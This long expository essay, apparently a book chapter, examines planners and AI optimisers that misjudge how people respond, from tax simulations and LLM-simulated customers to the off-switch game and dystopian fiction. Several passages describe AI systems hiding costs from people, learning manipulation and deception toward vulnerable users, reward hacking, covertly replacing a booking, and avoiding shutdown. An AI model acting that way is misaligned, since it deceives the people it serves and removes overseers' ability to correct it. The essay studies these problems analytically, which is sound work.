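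Their experiments used simulated people who chose routes across a grid containing lava. Some of the optimiser's mistakes about which routes a person could take did no harm on average. When the person could take the best route, imagining too many options helped the optimiser about as much as imagining too few hurt it. Losses were worst when the person could not take the best route, and the optimiser's list and the person's real options each included routes missing from the other. The average loss in those cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the optimiser's list included everything the person could do. Even in the worst group the typical loss was zero, but one case reached 24.7.

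Such extreme losses happen when the person's choice is the worst on the optimiser's list of her options. Suppose someone can reach her destination only by long routes through lava, and takes the least bad of them. If the optimiser's list wrongly includes shorter and safer routes, it will infer that she enjoys lava and long walks, when she dislikes both.

A courier may accept $4 orders because she believes she will be offered less work later if she refuses them. If the platform's model assumes that she was free to refuse, each order she accepts counts as evidence that $4 is enough. People will therefore look more content in the records of a system that is better at preventing refusals.

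### Users who know that a system is learning

The Boltzmann model also assumes that people choose between options without thinking about what an observer will learn, but users of recommendation systems often do think about this. Suppose playing a song is worth 1 more to a listener than skipping it, and β is 1. The model predicts that she will play it 73% of the time. But if she thinks that playing it will also bring a week of similar songs, which she values at −2, she will skip it 73% of the time, and the system will wrongly infer that she dislikes the song.

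Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested for such behaviour in 2024, using a music player they had built. They told some participants that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they tried to steer recommendations in everyday life, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too much of them.

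A designer could add the expected effect on future recommendations to r(c), but would then have to know what each user believes about the algorithm. Those beliefs may be wrong, like the beliefs of job applicants who play down their intuition for an AI assessor. The recommendations may also change users' tastes, which is a separate problem. Unlike most of the gaming in earlier examples, this kind is often an attempt to help the system serve the user better. It misleads the system only because the system's model of people leaves it out.

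### Taxpayers trained in a simulation

Designers can simulate people who learn how to respond to a policy, instead of assuming their responses in advance. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) does this for income tax. Its simulated economy has four agents who gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Some agents earn more per house than others. A planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learn by trial and error to get the most money for the least effort, while the planner learns to maximise equality multiplied by productivity.

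As the agents learn, the planner's problem changes, and vice versa. A planner that starts with random high taxes can teach the agents that work is never worthwhile, after which no tax schedule looks good. The researchers therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then introduced the planner and gradually raised the maximum tax rate from 10% to 100%.

They compared the result with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate on each extra dollar at a given income:

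rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is the weight the government puts on people above that income, and α describes how incomes are spread. The *elasticity*, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share of each extra dollar they keep goes up by 1%. This number is the formula's entire model of people. If G is 0.2 and α is 2, the best rate is 44% when e is 0.5 and 29% when e is 1.

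The trained planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity. It raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with an economy without taxes.

The agents also learned to game the tax, although nobody had programmed them to. When tax rates were lower in the top brackets, they alternated between high and low incomes. If the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 20% on anything above that, an agent who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, but would pay 70 by earning 200 in the first year and nothing in the second. The planner's results include the effect of this gaming, because the planner and the agents learned at the same time.

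A second paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reports a gain over the Saez formula of 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. It also gives a reason why the formula fell short. When the planner raised a rate that only the most skilled builder paid, the builder bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled agents earned less from selling them. An analyst who compared agents' tax rates with their incomes would estimate the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best in this economy with a value of about 3. In the example above, using 3 instead of 0.87 would cut the rate from 31% to 12%. If taxpayers trade with each other, measuring how each one responds to her own tax is therefore not enough to set the rate well.

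Zheng and colleagues write that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because the agents adapt to every policy the planner tries. The method does avoid treating behaviour as fixed, but the researchers chose what the agents wanted and could do. The agents could move income between years, so that way of gaming the tax appeared in the simulation. They could not hide income, emigrate, strike or vote the planner out, so more training could not have revealed those responses. Zheng and colleagues model only rational behaviour and conclude that their results are not ready for use in real policy.

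### The tax schedule meets real people

The 2020 experiments included a test on Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four controlled the characters in the simulated economy for five minutes at a time, under each of four tax systems in random order. Each person received $5 plus a bonus that depended on how well they did. The average total was $11.26 for about half an hour.

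Zheng and colleagues had to change the economy for human players. They turned off trading, because participants found every version of the trading screen too hard to use. They also divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three, because people earned less than the trained agents. Finally, they replaced the planner with one fixed tax schedule chosen from those it had learned.

This schedule clearly beat having no taxes on equality multiplied by productivity, but it did only about as well as the Saez rates, so the 16% advantage did not carry over. On a second measure, which gives more weight to poorer players, it beat all three alternatives by a statistically significant margin. That is a respectable result for a policy learned without any data on people, although trading was what had made the Saez formula fall short in the simulation.

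Unlike the trained agents, people also blocked each other's way to wood and stone and trapped each other in corners. The agents had no reason to do so, perhaps because they could profit by trading with their neighbours.

The test could hardly have detected resistance to a tax. The researchers told participants not to communicate, so they could not plan anything together. The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 rounds for very low output, which they attributed to poor connections and players who did not move. The same rule would have excluded a group that stopped work in protest at its taxes.

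### Workers played by a language model

A language model can supply a more varied population, because it can play both an entrepreneur who resents taxes and a teacher who does not mind them. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Each worker had a short written biography and a skill level drawn from American census data, and chose how many hours a week to work. The same language model played the planner, which proposed changes to the tax rates and saw how welfare changed.

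In the main setting, each worker also judged whether the tax was acceptable to someone with her biography, and an unacceptable tax reduced her welfare. The planner needed to give workers time to respond. It reached 62% of the best possible welfare when it changed the rates every 8 steps and 90% when it changed them every 128 steps.

The planner's final schedule raised total welfare by 93% over actual American tax rates. A schedule that the researchers based on Saez's approach, and tuned starting from the planner's solution, raised it by 114%. A Saez schedule also outperformed the planner's in a simpler setting with three tax brackets. The abstract nonetheless claims that the planner improved on Saez's approach.

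These percentages depend on how the language model simulates taxpayers' satisfaction. Karten and colleagues set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a worker's welfare would halve if she were one tax bracket away from what she found acceptable. A tax schedule can therefore score very well by making simulated workers say they are satisfied. The workers' incomes closely match census data, but that is not evidence of how Americans would react to a new tax.

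In some runs, the workers could vote, unlike the taxpayers in the earlier simulation. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. In a society of 100, the workers replaced the planner almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on who won. Karten and colleagues present voting as a way to soften the Lucas critique, since the rules can now change along with the economy. But the losing worker in the society of three could only work fewer hours and vote again, with no way to refuse to pay or organise a campaign.

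### Simulated customers who are too easy to please

Simulated taxpayers are hard to check against real ones because governments rarely try out taxes for research. Simulated customers are easier to check. Companies already test their customer service AI agents on customers played by language models, and researchers can put real people in the same conversations.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same parts. They combined several measures of behaviour and judgement into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best language model scored 76.0.

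The gap was widest in style of communication, which covers politeness, wordiness and punctuation. People scored 87.4 on this part. Among the 16 models in the main results, scores ran from 22.1 to 60.8. For each feature of style, the score is

100 × 2 × (the smaller value) / (the sum of the two values)

If people used polite words in 10% of their messages and a model used them in 30%, the score for politeness would be 50. The style score averages several such features, so it does not show how much of the gap is due to politeness.

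Simulated customers also gave all their details at once, showed little real uncertainty and, when the agent made a mistake, tried something else instead of complaining as people would. This made the agents look more successful than they were with people. The simulated customers also rated the service too highly. GPT-5.1, for instance, overrated it by 18% of the scale.

Many of these models are no longer the strongest available. But Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. The four models that other researchers had trained to simulate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2, lower than most of the general-purpose models.

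### Customers who decide not to buy

The people in that study had instructions to book a flight or return a purchase, so none of them could change their minds. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations in which customers were free to lose interest. The data came from a Chinese matchmaking service whose AI sales agent talks to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

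Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each. At each point, a language model received the real conversation so far and the parent's profile, and wrote the parent's next message. A second language model sorted the real and the simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

| | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who did not buy: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
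| Parents who did not buy: considering a purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Parents who did not buy: deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Parents who bought: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Parents who bought: considering a purchase | 33.7% | 46.6% |

In one case, a real parent replied that she was busy, while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The simulation turned many refusals into interest, though it did not produce false sales. The effect was strong after a sales pitch, when 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones showed a parent considering a purchase. A sales agent trained on these simulated parents would learn to pitch too often.

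As a remedy, Chen told the language model that it may be bored, impatient or evasive, and measured the result on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Simulated versions of the parents who did not buy had been 0.40 of a stage too keen, and the instruction reduced this to 0.10. But simulated versions of the parents who did buy went from 0.09 too keen to 0.19 too reluctant. Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested without learning which parents should be uninterested.

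That conclusion is too harsh, because a perfect simulator would show a similar pattern. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations with the agent, and one is about to ask the price while the other is about to say she is busy. A simulator given only the conversation can at best produce each reply half the time. On average, its simulated parent will be keener than the parent who leaves and more reluctant than the one who buys. In the original data, 72% of parents did not buy. If the errors are weighted in that proportion, the simulated parents are on average only 0.02 of a stage too keen after the instruction, compared with 0.31 before it. The instruction may have fixed most of what could be fixed, although an average near zero can hide errors that cancel out.

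The result for the model without the instruction is more reliable, since its messages were too keen for both groups. Still, the study has a single author, covers one company in a setting where people often refuse indirectly, and relies on a language model to label the messages. Its title is also too broad for the test, because each comparison begins with a message that a real parent sent, so the study never compares the simulation with a parent who stopped replying.

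### From customers to citizens

These results give planners good reason to worry about using language models to predict political resistance. If a model replaces "busy" with a question about the price, it may also replace a parent's outrage at a 7.15 start with a polite request for more information. A simulated town that raises no objections is therefore weak evidence that a real town would raise none.

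But neither study measures political resistance, which differs from declining a purchase. A customer can say no alone and lose nothing, but someone who refuses to pay a tax risks a penalty, and her decision depends on how many others will refuse. She also cannot switch governments the way a customer can switch sellers. The Boston parents had to act together over a shared grievance, and took sixteen days to defeat the new timetable, whereas these studies follow one customer at a time through a short conversation.

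A language model could also overestimate resistance. These models learn from text, and people who are angry about a policy write more about it than people who put up with it, so a model asked to play a city's residents might produce far more protest than the real residents would. Only a comparison with how people responded to real policies, including those who stayed silent, could settle this. The comparison would also have to use events from after the model's training, because a model that has read about Boston can repeat what happened there without being able to predict the next case.

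### The case for simulating people

Simulations are still attractive because old records do not show how people will respond to a new policy, and experiments such as the fine in Haifa can leave lasting damage. A planner can try thousands of tax schedules on simulated workers without harming anyone.

Language models can also reproduce real people's opinions quite well, given enough information. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. It predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Such interviews are much better evidence about a person than a census profile and an invented biography. However, the 85% figure is for survey answers, not for reactions to a particular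 policy.

The strongest argument for simulation is that it can reveal problems that people can then check for themselves, even if its forecasts are inaccurate. The tax planner's designers learned that their schedule rewarded people for bunching their income into alternate years, which they could have checked by hand once they knew to look. If a simulated parent asks who will look after her six-year-old at two in the afternoon, officials can ask real parents the same question, however unrealistic she is in other respects. They would be wrong to treat the number of simulated parents who did not object as a forecast.

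## Optimisers that do predict resistance

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) reject the view that adaptation will become less of a problem as models improve. Even a planner who distrusts simulated citizens may hold this view, reasoning that people who adapt are only harder to predict than people who do not, and that a capable enough system would learn to predict them too. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues call an AI system solipsistic if its designers treat the world as fixed and unresponsive to what the system does.

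### Exploitation that undermines itself

Their central claim is that an optimiser that exploits a past regularity gives other people a reason to end it, and that harder exploitation ends it sooner. They call such optimisation *self-undermining*. Let J_train be the score that past records imply for a policy θ, and J_deploy the score once people have responded. The property holds at θ if

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

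The adjustment that raises the forecast fastest makes the real result worse. In the town's car park, for example, records from the years of free parking show demand of 10, but demand falls by half a unit for each unit of the charge.

| Charge | Gain implied by the old records | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 7 | 45.5 | 21 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 |

Up to a charge of 5, the forecast and the actual gain rise together. Between 5 and 10 the forecast keeps rising while the actual gain falls, so the property holds only in that range.

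Trivedi and colleagues list four conditions that produce the property if people respond strongly enough:

- Everyone else chooses a best response to the policy.
- Those responses change smoothly as the policy changes.
- The adjustment would improve the real result if nobody responded to it.
- The responses hurt the optimiser.

Their proof sketch adds a direct effect to an indirect one. At a charge of 6, demand is 7. Raising the charge slightly would gain the town 1 per unit of increase if those drivers stayed, but it loses 3 because some of them leave.

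The conclusion is close to the assumptions, because if responses hurt the optimiser, large enough responses will outweigh any direct gain. The fourth condition also fails in some familiar cases, such as the college whose applicants learn the subject in order to pass. The second fails when parents put up with a timetable for years and then organise within a week.

Two of the paper's larger claims go beyond its proof. The formula compares the directions of two slopes and does not include time, so it cannot show that harder exploitation brings *faster* adaptation. Trivedi and colleagues also expect more capable systems to provoke sharper changes in behaviour, but they do not prove this. Both are plausible when people lose more from exploitation, since evaders have more reason to move their false claims if the agency audits every deduction than if it audits a tenth of them. But a more capable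 optimiser might also find patterns that people do not notice or would lose too much by changing.

An optimiser that relies on old records also has this property. A town that knows how demand responds will stop at 5. To answer the reply, Trivedi and colleagues need a separate argument that a system cannot learn this response well enough.

### Limits on predicting the response

They give three reasons. First, nobody has records of how people behave around a system that does not yet exist. Second, people may change their behaviour because they expect the system to predict it. If the system models that expectation, people may adjust to that too, and its designers must cut off the regress somewhere. Third, there are too many people, firms and programs to model together, and the usual shortcut of treating the others as fixed again leaves out how they adapt.

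None of these limits makes prediction impossible. The town can learn a lot by trying two charges, and it needs the slope of demand rather than a model of every driver. The fixed-point results show that a forecaster can allow for the effect of publishing a forecast and still be right. The limits matter most when a system is new, affects many people at once and gives them a reason to organise.

Trivedi and colleagues point to financial markets, where decades of modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders exploit any pattern they can predict until it disappears. But markets are an extreme case, because traders have money, computers and rivals looking for the same pattern, while couriers and rice farmers have far fewer means of responding. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which language models retaliated unforgivingly in repeated games and failed to coordinate.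 Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the study is weak evidence of what further progress will do.

The paper's opening example offers a better argument. Three AI booking systems compete for restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each makes phantom reservations to secure seats for its own users, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants while hundreds of people cannot eat. Even if each system predicted the others perfectly, all three would carry on, because any system that stopped alone would lose tables for its users. Stopping this requires a shared rule, such as a deposit on every booking, which no system can create by forecasting better.

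Trivedi and colleagues add that a perfect forecast would not make a plan legitimate, because people in an open society can demand reasons for important decisions and contest them. Part of this argument is a prediction that people will resist plans they consider illegitimate, which a perfect forecast would already include. The rest is a moral claim. Boston would have owed parents a hearing even if it had correctly predicted that they would submit to a 7.15 start.

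### Foreseeing opposition with the wrong objective

As with the ambulance, better prediction can make matters worse when the objective is wrong. Suppose a city uses an optimiser to cut the cost of school buses, and a plan saves nothing if parents block it.

| Option | Saving if the plan survives | Chance that it survives | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change, with the costs to families explained | $10 million | 20% | $2 million |
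| Small change, with the costs explained | $4 million | 90% | $3.6 million |
| Large change, with the costs left out | $10 million | 60% | $6 million |

An optimiser that ignores resistance chooses the large change and predicts savings of $10 million. One that predicts resistance, and must explain the costs, chooses the small change, the compromise people hope a better human model will produce. If it can also decide what to tell parents, the same forecasts lead it to leave the costs out, because the objective counts only dollars, not whether parents understood what they were accepting. Persuading parents, or gradually changing what they want from a school day, could raise the score in the same way.

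In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) discusses how an advanced AI system could be clever enough to pursue an elaborate plan but too stupid to see that nobody wants it, a question people often ask her. A decade ago she worried about stupid systems, such as a robot that tidies a room by knocking down a house of cards. Language models can now predict that the owner would mind. But they are trained to maximise a reward that designers infer from human feedback, and that reward may stand for something other than what people want. A coding assistant that is rewarded when engineers deploy its changes may learn to get changes deployed, whether or not they are good.

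If such a system predicts that people would object, it has a reason to hide what it is doing and to stop them from interfering. If it wrongly predicts that they would approve, it has no such reason, so it will work in the open and people will have many chances to correct it. Dragan concludes that a system unaware of its misalignment is easier to correct, even though its model of people is worse.

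She states that this assumes designers have given the system an incentive to ask for oversight of consequential decisions. If an unaware system acted at once and did permanent damage, nobody would have time to correct it. Openness also helps only if someone can recognise the fault. The town's second-best parking charge was in plain view, but the forecasts came true every month and so gave no sign that anything was wrong.

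The obvious remedy is to make the system's objective its own prediction of what people want. Dragan thinks this is promising but not yet dependable. She describes asking a model whether, if real improvements were too costly, it would make people merely believe they were happy. Its answer was no when she asked for an explanation and yes when she asked for only a yes or no.

### The power to steer people

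How much a system can gain by changing people depends on its hold over them. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means fitting people as they are, from *steering*, which means moving them towards behaviour that suits the system better. They measure the capacity to steer as *performative power*:

P = the largest value, over all changes f that a firm could make, of the average distance between each person's present data and their data under f

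Suppose a video service has 1,000 users and could make either of two changes. One would alter 400 users' daily viewing by five minutes each, an average of two minutes across all users. The other would alter everyone's viewing by one minute. The service's performative power over viewing time is two minutes, the larger of the two averages.

Under certain smoothness conditions, a firm can gain from steering at most a constant multiple of P. A firm with no performative power has to take people's behaviour as given, much as a small wheat farmer has to take the market price. In a simple model of competition, a firm's power is greatest when it is a monopoly, rises with personalised predictions and falls when people have outside options. Two firms whose services are perfect substitutes have none. Few real services are that interchangeable; someone who leaves a social network, for example, also leaves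 her contacts behind.

Researchers have measured part of this power with a browser extension that rearranges search results. Consistently moving the top result down changed its traffic by as much as 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner then consider a shopping site that gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. Using four fifths of the measured effect to be cautious, they multiply

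0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

This is the share of the site's traffic that Google could influence. The 66% was measured, while the 30% depends on the assumed shares. Neither number shows whether users gain or lose, because performative power measures only how much people's behaviour changes, and a health app that persuades smokers to quit also has it.

### Changing what people want

A system can also improve its predictions by making people more predictable. Suppose a music service's listeners divide their time equally among three genres, so it predicts the next genre correctly a third of the time. If it plays mostly one genre until they choose that genre 90% of the time, it can be right 90% of the time without a better model of them. David Krueger and colleagues named this effect *auto-induced distributional shift* in 2020. Causing the shift helps a service that maximises accuracy over a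 year. It doesn't help one that maximises only the accuracy of its next prediction, though that service may still cause the shift by accident.

The example assumes that a listener already has her tastes before she uses the service. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that people form many preferences while choosing. People like a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results in terms of survival rather than mortality, even if the probabilities are identical. After choosing between two options, they often value the chosen one more than before. Preferences also come in layers, from momentary wants to practical goals, personal commitments and broad values, and these can conflict.

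Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how an AI system changes people's preferences, as well as how well it satisfies them. The changes should be ones that people endorse on reflection, when they understand the facts well and are protected from manipulation. Banning all influence would make little sense, since schools and anti-smoking campaigns also try to change what people want.

It is hard to choose which preferences to judge the result by. Suppose a listener values an evening of jazz at 8 and an evening of pop at 4. After a month of little but pop, she values pop at 9 and jazz at 3. An evening of pop is 4 points worse than an evening of jazz by her old tastes, but 6 points better by her new ones. An optimiser that maximises her eventual rating will change her tastes, because she will then rate pop at 9, while she originally rated jazz at only 8. Asking whether she endorses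 the change is a useful check only if the service has not shaped her answer as well.

It is also hard to tell whether a recommender system changed its users or responded to changes in them. Trivedi and colleagues cite research showing that YouTube users move from milder to more extreme content, and that recommendations can lead to such content. These findings do not show that the recommendations caused the move, since some viewers may have gone looking for more extreme content.

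### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports experiments that used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to single them out and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

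This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. An auditor who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. She would need to sample 149 users to be 95% sure of including at least one.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training can discover when some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users would reward it. Real people may do so less often, since the simulated customers in earlier studies were too easy to please. Dragan does cite an experiment with human evaluators, on a task where the researchers knew the right measure of success. Training on their feedback produced answers that the evaluators rated more highly but that were worse.

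A system can learn this kind of concealment without predicting that anyone would object. In Dragan's example, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant replaces someone else's booking with hers. She sees a reservation and approves, so training reinforces everything that led to her approval, including the replacement she did not see. This makes Dragan's argument less reassuring, because a system that has not detected its own misalignment can still learn behaviour that hides it from people. A related problem is that someone with an addiction may approve of replies that feed it even though she wants to quit, so her feedback reflects a momentary want rather than her goal.

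### The off-switch game

All these systems seek approval and try to avoid opposition. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that instead treats opposition as evidence about its objective. The system aims to do what is good for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to her by proposing the action and letting her allow it or press the off switch.

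*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game to two possible preferences and a fixed chance that the person decides rationally. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the system off is worth 0. She can tell which value the action has but makes the wrong decision with probability p, while the system has access only to the probabilities.

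acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

deferring: 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

| Chance that the person errs | Value of deferring | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

Deferring is better if p is below 0.4. At 50% the person's decision is a coin toss, unrelated to whether the action is good, so deferring is worth half as much as acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that, in general, a system never gains by deferring to a person it models as a random event, like lightning striking its power supply.

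If the action is good with probability q, where q is at least one half, and the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring wins when

p < 1 − q

The right-hand side is the system's own chance of being wrong, so the system does better to defer to anyone who errs less often than it would. A system that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. This threshold rises when the possible loss is severe. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, acting is worth 4.9 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 14.9p. The system should then defer to anyone who errs less than about a third of the time.

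Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. They use the Boltzmann model but divide by β instead of multiplying, so a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 5, a person errs 12% of the time when the action is worth ±10, but 45% of the time when it is worth ±1. A system that is 60% sure would defer on the important decision and act alone on the trivial one. People do not always behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch however much is at stake.

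Designers cannot solve the problem by making a system doubt everything. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and no action 0. If the evidence makes an action 90% likely to be good and the person errs 20% of the time, acting is worth 8 on average and deferring is worth 7. A system built to ignore that evidence would defer anyway and lose 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a system is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

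### Resistance as information

If the person in the first example errs 10% of the time and she presses the switch, the chance that the action was good falls from 60% to 14%. A system that aims at her good should then stop, for the same reason that she wants it to. If she errs 40% of the time, her objection lowers the chance only to 50%. Stopping is then no better than going ahead, which is why deferring to her stops being useful at p = 0.4.

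This gives the system a reason to be honest. The bus optimiser gained by leaving out the costs because it counted opposition only as a threat to the plan. If it were unsure how much those costs mattered, and treated objections as evidence, hiding the costs would stop it from finding out. If parents have not heard that school will finish at two in the afternoon, their silence is not evidence of how much they would mind.

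Real opposition is harder to interpret than one person's use of an off switch. An objection helps the system judge a plan only if people would be less likely to object when the plan is good. If a timetable hurts a few families badly and helps many slightly, the families it hurts will protest whether or not the total gains exceed the losses. Their protest shows who is losing, and perhaps how much, but hardly anything about the net effect. People who learn that objections influence decisions also have a reason to exaggerate. The off-switch game avoids both problems by including only one person, whose interests the system shares.

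### When deference fails

Even with one person, uncertainty alone does not guarantee the result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a system must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone when the person is not fully rational, but it does not prove that uncertainty is enough. By the figures above, a system that is only 60% sure still does better by acting if the person errs 45% of the time. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes, a robot cannot always trust a person to be rational.

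A rational person may also lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a system that knows things the person does not. Even when she reasons perfectly, the best joint strategy sometimes has the system avoid shutdown. More communication never lowers their expected shared payoff, but limited communication can make the system defer less. If a user orders an assistant to stop because of a fire alarm that only the assistant can see is faulty, her order is a poor guide to her interests. An outsider could not easily distinguish that case from one in which the assistant is wrong.

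*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out a further condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. A system that could learn this elsewhere would have less reason to leave the decision to her. The game also fixes her preferences in advance. If the system could change them, her consent would partly reflect the system's own influence, so treating it as evidence of what she wants would be circular.

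*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that the argument depends on the designers having built the system's uncertainty correctly. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A system can be uncertain only among the possibilities its designers included. If a programming error leaves it sure that a harmful action is good, then 1 − q is zero and nobody is reliable enough for it to defer to. Carey shows that mistakes in the system's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command, and argues that mistakes in its starting beliefs can do the same.

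An off switch matters most after other safeguards have failed, which is also when designers have least reason to trust the system's beliefs. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers can verify. He finds that simple versions of this also have problems, but engineers have a better chance of checking one module than everything a system believes about what people want.

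## How fiction has depicted planners and the people they govern

Novelists described planners with poor models of people long before anyone modelled the problem mathematically. Some fictional planners don't account for how people will respond, some hide their forecasts so that nobody can respond, and others build the response into the plan.

### What the planners leave out

In 1863 the Russian radical Nikolai Chernyshevsky published *What Is to Be Done?*, a novel in which people who understand their real interests live together happily in a palace of glass and metal. Fyodor Dostoyevsky's *Notes from the Underground*, published the following year, is partly a reply. Its narrator, a retired civil servant in St Petersburg, addresses planners who expect science to work out what is good for people and to list every human action in advance, like entries in a table of logarithms.

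The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* accuses planners of leaving a person's wish to choose for himself, even stupidly, off their list of human advantages. They compiled the list from statistical averages and economic formulas, and it includes prosperity, wealth, freedom and peace. He thinks people will sometimes give up all of these to make their own choices. Even if planners drowned a man in happiness, he says, the man would play some nasty trick on them to prove that he is "a man and not a piano-key".

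The planners could try adding independence to the list, but the narrator replies that it fits no classification. He has a point, because this wish depends on the forecast itself. Suppose the planners announce each morning whether he will go for a walk, and he always does the opposite. No announcement can be right, as with the school that helped every student below a cut-off. But the planners can easily control such a man by announcing the opposite of what they want, such as saying he will go out when they want him to stay at home.

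The narrator says that if planners could calculate even his defiance, a man would go mad on purpose to be rid of reason. In game theory, the similar advice to a player whose opponent is trying to guess his move is to choose at random. If a man chose at random each day whether to go out, the planners' predictions about him would be right about half the time, whatever they announced. They would still know a good deal about a city of such men, since about half of them would go out each day.

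Nobody builds the crystal palace in *Notes from Underground*, so its failure is only the narrator's prediction, and he half retracts it. He swears that he does not believe a word he has written, then adds that perhaps he does. He also says that he would follow anyone who showed him something better, which would mean the planners have the wrong objective and could correct it. Dostoyevsky claims in a note that men like the narrator must exist in Russian society, but a plan can survive a few of them. The narrator's argument therefore also needs his claim that a rebel would be sure to find followers, which he supports only with his low opinion of human nature.

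In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), planners achieve the output and material comfort they pursue, but they leave out people's wish to be useful. The novel is set in a future United States where machines do nearly all the work and a computer called EPICAC XIV decides how much of everything the country will make. Tests sort people into a small class of engineers and managers and a large class who can join the army or a public works corps.

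Vonnegut imagines planners who can capture a worker's practical skill, which Scott thought no plan could contain. Engineers have recorded a machinist's movements, and the factory's lathes now run on the recording. The machinist is proud that they chose him, but he no longer has a job.

The novel's premises explain the resentment, but the revolt is harder to explain, because most people should prefer to stay home and let others take the risks. One of its leaders admits that he never expected to win. He wanted to put an objection on the record, a motive that a model of self-interested choice would miss. After crowds wreck the machines in the town of Ilium, some of the same people start repairing them because they enjoy the work. They seem to have cared more about having something to do than about getting rid of the machines.

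### A definition that keeps growing

In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), people mostly obey the planners' machines, and their obedience makes the disaster worse. Thousands of flying machines called watchbirds patrol the United States to prevent murder. They detect the brain waves and glandular changes that precede most killings, and they stun the attacker. Some killers give no such signs, and the manufacturers estimate that watchbirds unable to learn would stop only 70% of murders, so they let the machines extend their own definition of murder. The definition starts as violence by one living organism that stops the functions of another.

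Violent crime falls by half, then by half again. But the watchbirds also start to protect cattle from slaughterhouse workers and a condemned prisoner from his executioners. Later they protect fish, flies, crops and parked cars. A patient dies because a watchbird stops the surgeon from operating.

People soon learn what the watchbirds punish and stop doing it, so farmers leave their crops in the fields and famine begins. The fault is in the watchbirds' objective, not in anyone's prediction of how people respond to electric shocks. The chief engineer admits that everyone assumed the watchbirds would think about murder as people do. Gelsen, a manufacturer who shared the general enthusiasm until a few days before the launch, replies that the makers would have to know exactly what murder is before they could write the exceptions.

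The watchbirds also misread their own records. Suppose a town has ten attempted murders a week, and the definition of murder then expands to include killing flies, which adds 990 attempts. Recorded attempts rise a hundredfold although nobody has changed their behaviour. In the story, the watchbirds take such a rise as proof that their methods are too mild, and begin to kill. They could have avoided the mistake by also counting attempts under the old definition.

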